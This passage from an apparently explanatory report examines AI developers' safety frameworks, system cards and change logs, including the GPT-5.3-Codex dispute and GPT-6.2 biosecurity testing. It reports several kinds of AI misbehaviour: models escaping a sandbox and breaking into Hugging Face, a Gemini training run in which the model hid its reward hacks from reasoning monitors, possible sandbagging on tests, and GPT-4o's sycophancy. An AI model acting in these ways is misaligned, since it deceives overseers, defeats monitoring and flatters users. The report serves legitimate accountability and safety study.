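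OpenAI may also make an exception and lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met.

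As a last step, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Version 2 has a change log that gives reasons for some of the changes from the previous version. According to the log, for example, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work.

An investigator could learn from the framework which records should exist. For a High model there should be a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report describing the protections and their limits, and a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning. If OpenAI could not produce one of these, that would be evidence that it had not followed its own process. But the investigator would first have to establish that the rule applied to the model, a point on which OpenAI and its critics disagreed in February 2026.

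### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset level on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group said a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do.

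The disagreement comes down to how to read one row of a table. For each threshold, OpenAI sets out the capability, the risk that could follow and the safeguards. This is the High row for cybersecurity, abridged:

| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Attacks become more numerous. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around sandboxes or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to control its other risks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment"; help for cyberdefence |

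On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards as soon as it treated the model as High capability. The instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" applies when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, and it contains no condition about autonomy.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of the model's autonomy. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column. On this reading, the misalignment safeguards address a particular risk that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose.

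The rest of the framework gives each side some support. OpenAI headed the safeguards column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard belongs to a risk. But elsewhere the framework lists arguments OpenAI might use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of its safeguards case, rather than use it as a reason not to make one. The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, although OpenAI's explains why the risk column mentions autonomy at all.

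Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts' judgement, including the SAG's, supported this conclusion, but OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The other evidence in the card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks, but OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's AI testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

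OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. On autonomy, it took the lack of firm evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards, even though it had no robust test that could have supplied it. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

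The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI seemed unwilling to admit it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The Midas Project also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

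The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no known public ruling on the disputed clause as of early December 2026. The state sued OpenAI in November, after the company's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies", but the state sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law.

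The July attack also weakened OpenAI's position on autonomy, at least for its later models. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) that models which had worked on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's own reading now required the safeguards. Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level. Johnston mostly agreed but noted another unclear phrase: one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical.

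OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised in February. On 28 May 2026 it issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework for the purposes of California law. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks almost word for word but omits the misalignment safeguards and the instruction to halt. If someone made the Midas Project's complaint today, OpenAI could reply that the disputed clause isn't in the document the law covers.

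### Interpreting a rule while applying it

OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the system card for the model's release. By then it knew the consequences of each reading. The system card is therefore primary evidence of how OpenAI read the rule in February 2026, but weak evidence of what it had intended in April 2025. An explanation from 2025, before OpenAI had a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, would have been far more convincing, as would drafts or internal emails from the time.

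Other companies have had similar disputes about scope. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The departure was obvious because the rule gave a number, but a precise threshold is of little use if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers.

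Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

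A developer can prevent some of these arguments by defining which models a rule covers and stating what happens if it can't measure one of the conditions. Someone also has to decide the cases that remain unclear. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is in doubt. This makes it clear who decides, but the group consists of OpenAI leaders.

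### Have companies weakened their promises to pause?

Companies can also change a rule openly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if they approached dangerous thresholds. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims about their conduct and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That limitation matters less for this finding, because anyone can check how a promise's wording changed by comparing two dated versions.

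For OpenAI, the comparison only partly supports the finding. The day after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came out, Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Version 2 allows the release of High models with sufficient safeguards, and contains the exception for rivals' releases. OpenAI's reason for the exception was that another company's poorly protected model could raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. But "High" in version 2 refers to what a model can do before safeguards, so whether OpenAI simply raised its limit depends on what "medium risk" measured.

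Version 2 of OpenAI's framework still contains the instruction to halt at the Critical level, but the exception may weaken it. The exception lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" it requires, and someone could argue that this includes the halt because it appears in the safeguards column.

Anthropic retreated more clearly. Gallagher reports that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute describes its replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of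 pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

If a rating would force a company to stop work, the company has a strong motive to find that its model falls below that rating. A strict framework may therefore make the company's own test results less trustworthy, unless someone else checks them.

There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. The institute's main findings don't include the clauses or each company's reasons, so a careful reader would compare the versions before repeating the claim.

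A company may also pause after weakening its promise to do so. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had determined on 7 August that its model Astra might be Critical. Many Astra workloads remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, but others went ahead, so development slowed substantially without stopping completely. OpenAI did not say whether it thought it had met the framework's condition for continuing.

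### Why the version matters

In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarised the institute as warning that many companies were "quietly walking back safety commitments", but gave no dates for the changes. OpenAI's exception for rivals had been public for 15 months by then, and Fortune had covered it at once. A reader could easily have mistaken it for a new and secret retreat.

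An undated claim such as "OpenAI won't release a model above medium risk" can be true of one version of a framework and false of the next. A company may also have two frameworks in force at once. Gallagher points out that Anthropic published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, while its more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material update to publish the change and its reasons, so the copy on its website may not show what has changed.

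A citation should therefore identify the document, version, date and clause, and keep later interpretations separate from the rule. For the Codex dispute, it would name the High cybersecurity row in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, and, separately, OpenAI's interpretation of that row in the system card of 5 February 2026.

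## What can a model card or system card prove?

For most models, the model card or system card is the main public record of what happened when staff applied a safety framework. The framework itself can't show this, and the card is the only document developers routinely publish that connects test results to a particular model and a decision about it.

A card is strongest as evidence of what the company knew. If a developer reports a dangerous test result and releases the model the same day, it can't claim later that it was unaware of it. The card is weaker evidence that the result is correct, since the company usually ran the test. It is weakest as evidence that a model lacks some ability. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts.

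A longer card isn't necessarily more informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz skips the many items that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look the way anyone would expect.

### One claim in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capability. The biology rating is relatively easy to follow from test to release because an outside tester has published its own account of part of the work. OpenAI claims that Astra is High in biology but not Critical, and that its safeguards are good enough for release.

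OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering and production process without human intervention.

OpenAI's card separates the tests for the High rating from those for the Critical rating, and lists others as "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several tests. In one, Sequitur Research explored how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, and design a way to validate its first findings. This test is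 relevant to the second route to Critical, but a score in a simulation can't establish whether a model could make a real pathogen unaided. OpenAI had to judge that, and readers have to rely on the company's assurance that its judgement was sound.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, also tested the model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes Astra as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. This gives some support to a rating below Critical, if OpenAI rated the earlier models correctly.

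OpenAI protects Astra against biological misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate classifiers that screen for them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested each layer of protection, using versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. One test covered requests for ways to evade the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. With the classifiers off, an early version of Astra rarely refused these requests, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them at the same stage. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in the model's training, and the classifiers had compensated for it.

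This is good evidence that an outside test led OpenAI to change the model before launch. It is less clear how much the change achieved, because OpenAI may have corrected a general weakness or only the model's response to requests like those in the test, and a second run of the same test can't show which.

SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that its Safety Advisory Group and leadership considered the report in that time, and that customers received the same model SecureBio had tested. Outsiders can try the released model themselves, but only with the classifiers on.

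Anthropic faced a similar judgement in September. In the card for Fable 5.1, it placed the model below its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, "with some uncertainty". The admission is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic thought there was a 5% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold.

### What a reported test needs

Several groups have tried to standardize what developers report about their tests. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological capability. It asks developers to explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how they got the model to perform at its best, how the model and a comparison group did, and how they interpreted the results.

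*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of every kind. The researchers drew their list of reporting items from 52 papers on evaluation practice and checked it in interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Developers have rarely adopted new forms, so the researchers built software that assembles a record from data already published. The cards therefore mostly leave out decisions with no published trace, such as a testing plan made in advance. If a company ran five tests and published three, an evaluation card would not show that two were missing.

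One of the most important details in a card is which version of the model the developer tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a result for one may not hold for the other. The labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places.

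A score can mislead readers if it comes from a different version of the model than the one released. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick near the top of LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta released. Meta used that phrase in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. The released version later ranked far lower.

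A reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts. If an attacker can try ten times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer who reports only the 20% figure badly understates the danger, even though the figure is accurate. More effort doesn't always raise the score. In another correction to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic said the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "high" effort rather than "max", so testing only the top setting would have underestimated it.

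Safeguards can hide an ability too, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. SecureBio therefore also tested a version of Astra with no biological safeguards. A more recent worry is that a model may recognize a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

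Prompts, settings and scoring code show what a test was and let other people repeat it. Reuel and colleagues traced a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to the advanced questions in a smaller set called MATH-500, as run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two scores reported as "on MATH" could therefore come from different tests.

Most scores mean little without a baseline. A model that answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly might be far better or far worse than a virologist, and a reader can't tell which until virologists have taken the same test. The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a model gives novices dangerous help, a developer would compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. SecureBio needed only an earlier model as its baseline to show that Astra's refusals had got worse.

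Small tests produce uncertain results, so a card should give the number of questions and the margin of error. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test that uses 21 experimental results to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Suppose each result supplied one yes-or-no question and a model got 15 right, or 71%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the score would be consistent with either guessing or excellent forecasting.

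Even if a model refuses all of n dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at the same 95% confidence level. A model that refuses all 100 requests in a test might therefore still answer 3% of such requests, and someone who sent thousands would soon find one that works. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones attackers would send.

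One clear strength of Bio-Probe is that Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which can raise a model's score on a published test. OpenAI used results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public. But the academics supplied only the results. OpenAI designed and ran the test, which matters when deciding whether to treat it as outside evidence. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic at first did not mention that CAIS, an outside group, had contributed to one of the biology tests, and added this in the corrections two days later.

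### How well do developers report their tests?

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. They looked for basic settings that someone would need to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the maximum length of an answer. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

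The last figure may slightly understate what developers disclose. The software reads structured records, mostly from a shared repository, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions on page 140 of a system card. But a reader who wants to compare several models would also have trouble finding it.

Missing settings matter because different testers often report different results. When more than one organization had reported a result on the same metric, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such comparisons are rarely possible because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

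In an earlier study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined whether developers report on the harms that led Mitchell and colleagues to invent model cards. They scored 186 reports that developers issued at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by outsiders, on their coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and moderation. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

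The comparison favours the outsiders to some extent. The researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, but they included a developer's release report even if it never mentioned the subjects. The decline over time doesn't depend on this comparison, so it is stronger evidence. The researchers also identified subjects on which outsiders can't replace the developer, such as where training data came from, what training infrastructure the developer used and who moderated the content. In the interviews, developers said these disclosures often got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulator required them.

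A report can include all the right details and still fail to support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, founder of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, made this argument in a June 2025 essay on the dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's model o3 had matched or beaten human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model did not quite reach its "High" capability level, without explaining why or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models in these tests, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

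A company could fairly defend using judgement on the grounds that no multiple-choice test can show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so experts have to weigh the scores against evidence that is unsafe to publish. That doesn't explain why the company can't describe the judgement, including what would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

The reports have improved since then, at least in their organization. OpenAI now shows which tests it used for which threshold. In the Argon report, Google covers biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation separately. For each, it explains how the harm might occur, whether the model reached the threshold, and what outside testers did. The companies have also conceded some points they once had to argue. Once OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity, it has accepted that the model is dangerous, and the remaining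 question is whether the safeguards are good enough.

Readers still reject some of the conclusions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's card for its November models, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The section objects to Anthropic's assessment of one of the risks from models that act autonomously. Mowshowitz could make this objection only because Anthropic had published the assessment.

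### What happens when buyers ask the questions

Developers chose the format of most of the documents above. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the customers wrote the questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI to the public sector to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They also spent months observing the coalition's work.

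The FactSheets often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that agencies needed. Agencies wanted to assess risks before buying, but vendors tended to see the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Vendors also had reasons to be vague, including legal risk, the chance that competitors would read their answers, and uncertainty about how agencies would interpret them. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question, rather than whether the answers were accurate. Vendors generally had to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, but this requirement gave them no reason to make it informative.

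Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms helpful for starting a conversation in which an agency could ask follow-up questions, and they recommend combining the forms with demonstrations or outside tests. Most readers of a system card never get such a conversation, so they have to rely on the document largely as written.

The vendors interviewed were small, none with more than 200 staff, and many sold products such as survey analysis. OpenAI and Google have far more people to write documentation and far more critics to read it. But large companies have the same incentives, which a standard form doesn't remove, and open-ended questions let any company answer by describing its strengths.

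### Late and missing reports

A card published months after a model's release comes too late to inform early users' decisions to use the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and issued a short model card about three weeks later. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became "generally available". The series reached general availability in mid-June, twelve weeks after the public could first use the model.

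The technical report was on time by Google's rule, which counted from the date when Google declared the product finished. Critics counted from the date when people could first use the model, and possibly misuse it. The critics' date makes more sense for a safety document, because a model can do the same harm whether or not it is labeled "experimental". Google's rule would also let a company postpone its report for as long as it kept the label.

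Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but, as Stanford HAI noted, no technical report. The absence was conspicuous because Meta had published a long, detailed paper on Llama 3 the year before. Anyone could download Llama 4's weights and repeat the benchmarks, which OpenAI's and Google's customers couldn't do. But the weights don't show which tests Meta ran before the release or what it decided when it saw the results.

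Google now publishes sooner and in more detail. In November 2025, the month it released Gemini 3 Pro, it issued a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covering four areas of severe risk and, more tentatively, misalignment. Google announced its next major model as "rolling out soon" on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and published its account of the model's safety on 13 October. Even if some customers had access from the day of the announcement, they waited less than two weeks for that account. Updates between major versions are harder to track, as the dispute over Deep Think showed.

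### What Google found in a model's reasoning

The Argon report includes a result that Google could easily have left out. When an AI model writes out its reasoning before answering, its developer can check that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which the model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. A developer might be tempted to penalize the model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, but the model could then learn to take them without mentioning them.

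Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the full report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model hid by not mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions increased in proportion to the number of hacks, hidden hacks roughly quadrupled.

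Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison makes the penalty the most likely cause, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

The passage is good evidence of process and outcomes, and it is careful about scope. Google states that the run was small and not part of any production model, so the 36.4% is not an estimate of how often Argon hides its shortcuts. The admission is unflattering, but it helps Google in one respect, because the figures support its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. The finding is also awkward for every developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning, because the 61% drop looked like an improvement but came from a model that was getting worse.

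### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A full account of a weakness in the safeguards would help people exploit it, especially before the company has fixed it. The questions in a test such as SecureBio's could serve as instructions for evading screening. Training details may be very valuable to competitors. Publishing a test also tends to ruin it because the questions end up in the training data of later models, so Bio-Probe works only as long as its 21 results stay private.

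Some reasons for withholding information are less respectable. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that developers have avoided documenting their training data partly because they feared revealing that they had used it unlawfully. A reader can't distinguish this from protecting a trade secret, because the information is missing in both cases.

These reasons justify withholding some details much better than others. Misuse is a good reason to keep dangerous prompts private, but an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a biology test had 21 items. Competition may be a good reason to protect the software that gets the best performance out of a model. Neither reason explains why a company would omit which version it tested, how many questions it asked, how many times it ran the test, what the margin of error was or who did the work.

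A company can also describe what it has left out. It could publish one harmless sample question in place of a dangerous set. If it removed a result for security reasons, it could say so and name the outside body that has seen the result, so that readers know whom to ask about it.

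## What can release notes and change logs prove?

A system card describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. Developers often change a model after launch without renaming it, and the card then describes a version that customers no longer use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards.

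Release notes and change logs give the order and dates of changes to a model after its release. A reader can use them to work out whether the model started behaving oddly before or after an update, or whether a published test result still applies to the version on sale. A log is good evidence that the developer announced a change but weaker evidence of what the change did to the model, and it may be incomplete.

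### Versions, aliases and system prompts

A versioning protocol is a developer's set of rules for when a changed model gets a new name or number and how long the old version stays available. When the rules are unclear, names in one document may not match those in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of two ChatGPT models, compares them with the "GPT-5.5-Instant June Update". But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its running log of model changes, has no June entry for GPT-5.5 Instant. The nearest entry is dated 28 May 2026, and readers can't tell whether it concerns the same version.

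A model alias is a name that points to whichever version is current, while a dated model name stays with one version. Software that uses the alias switches to each new version automatically, perhaps without its developers noticing. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI moved the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" to a new version of GPT-4o and said a dated model with the same improvements would follow in the coming weeks. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found the announcement frustrating because the release notes consisted of a single tweet. OpenAI was still using aliases a year later, when developers could reach an updated GPT-5.2 Instant through "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). A researcher who tests a model through an alias should record the date, because the alias may point to a different model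 a week later.

In a deprecation notice, a developer announces that it will withdraw a model or feature, and when. The notice gives researchers a deadline for testing, since outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can no longer access. It is evidence only of a plan, so researchers need a later record to confirm the withdrawal. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate log for the product, the model was gone by 26 June.

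A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation to instruct the model on matters such as tone and tool use. Developers can change a model's behaviour within hours by editing the prompt, without retraining. If they publish it, outsiders can compare versions. Anthropic began publishing dated system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024. xAI began posting the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

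When OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026, it announced in a release note that the model would be more conversational but did not include the new wording there. A published prompt is direct evidence of a company's instructions only if the company uses that text. Users can try to check by asking the model to repeat its instructions, although it may refuse or misquote them.

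### What a useful entry contains

An ideal entry gives the exact version, the date, what changed and why, and who approved the change. It also includes a list of the tests that staff repeated, because without it readers can't tell whether the results in the system card still hold.

OpenAI's release note of 4 February 2026 covers the ChatGPT settings that control how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. On 10 January, OpenAI had reduced the reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings because it saw that users preferred faster responses. It had also reduced the time for Extended by mistake. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. Anyone who tested the model on Extended during those 25 days was therefore testing a weaker configuration than the label suggested. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the cuts, the tests behind them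 or who approved them.

Anthropic's corrections to its Fable 5 card were similarly specific, although they concerned the document and not the model. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote only one sentence in its entry of 5 November 2024. It announced that it had updated GPT-4o mini for users on the Free, Plus and Team plans and for people who weren't logged in, but didn't describe what had changed.

OpenAI had offered a partial excuse in an entry that August, writing that it would like to explain exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. This is plausible, since training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody planned. But a developer that can't describe the effects of a change can still list what it did in training and which tests it ran.

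### What a missing entry means

OpenAI doesn't record changes to its models regularly enough for a missing entry to show that nothing happened. Its models log has no entry from January 2026 for a cut to thinking time. Readers learned about the cut only when OpenAI reversed part of it. OpenAI also made no entry when it released a version of o4-mini that it withdrew less than a week later. It announced that withdrawal in June 2025, after monitoring tools detected more flagged content.

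Some changes appear in one log but not another. OpenAI recorded the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in its ChatGPT notes but not in its Model Release Notes. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an outside copy of the models log, has no entries between 18 August and 14 October, although GPT-6 Astra launched in that period. Releasebot may have missed entries, but the ChatGPT notes do cover the launch. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* is the Filipino edition of a third log, which covers all the company's products. A reader who doesn't find a change in one log should check the others before concluding that it didn't happen.

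### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its 25 April release note, the company wrote that it had improved when the model saved memories and how well it solved science and mathematics problems. It also said that "subtle changes to the way it responds" would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

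Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes praise that was often inappropriate and made people uncomfortable, and reproduces a post calling GPT-4o the most misaligned model ever released. Researchers call this tendency to please and agree with users sycophancy. On 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in TechRadar, 2025).

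Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The release note for 29 April records the rollback and the reason for it, but the models log has no entry for the system prompt change.

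OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published the same day, blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term user feedback. It did not explain how OpenAI had tested the update or decided to release it. A reader could have concluded that nobody at the company had seen any sign of trouble.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI had added a new source of ratings, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought that users' tendency to reward agreeable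 answers had probably made the problem worse.

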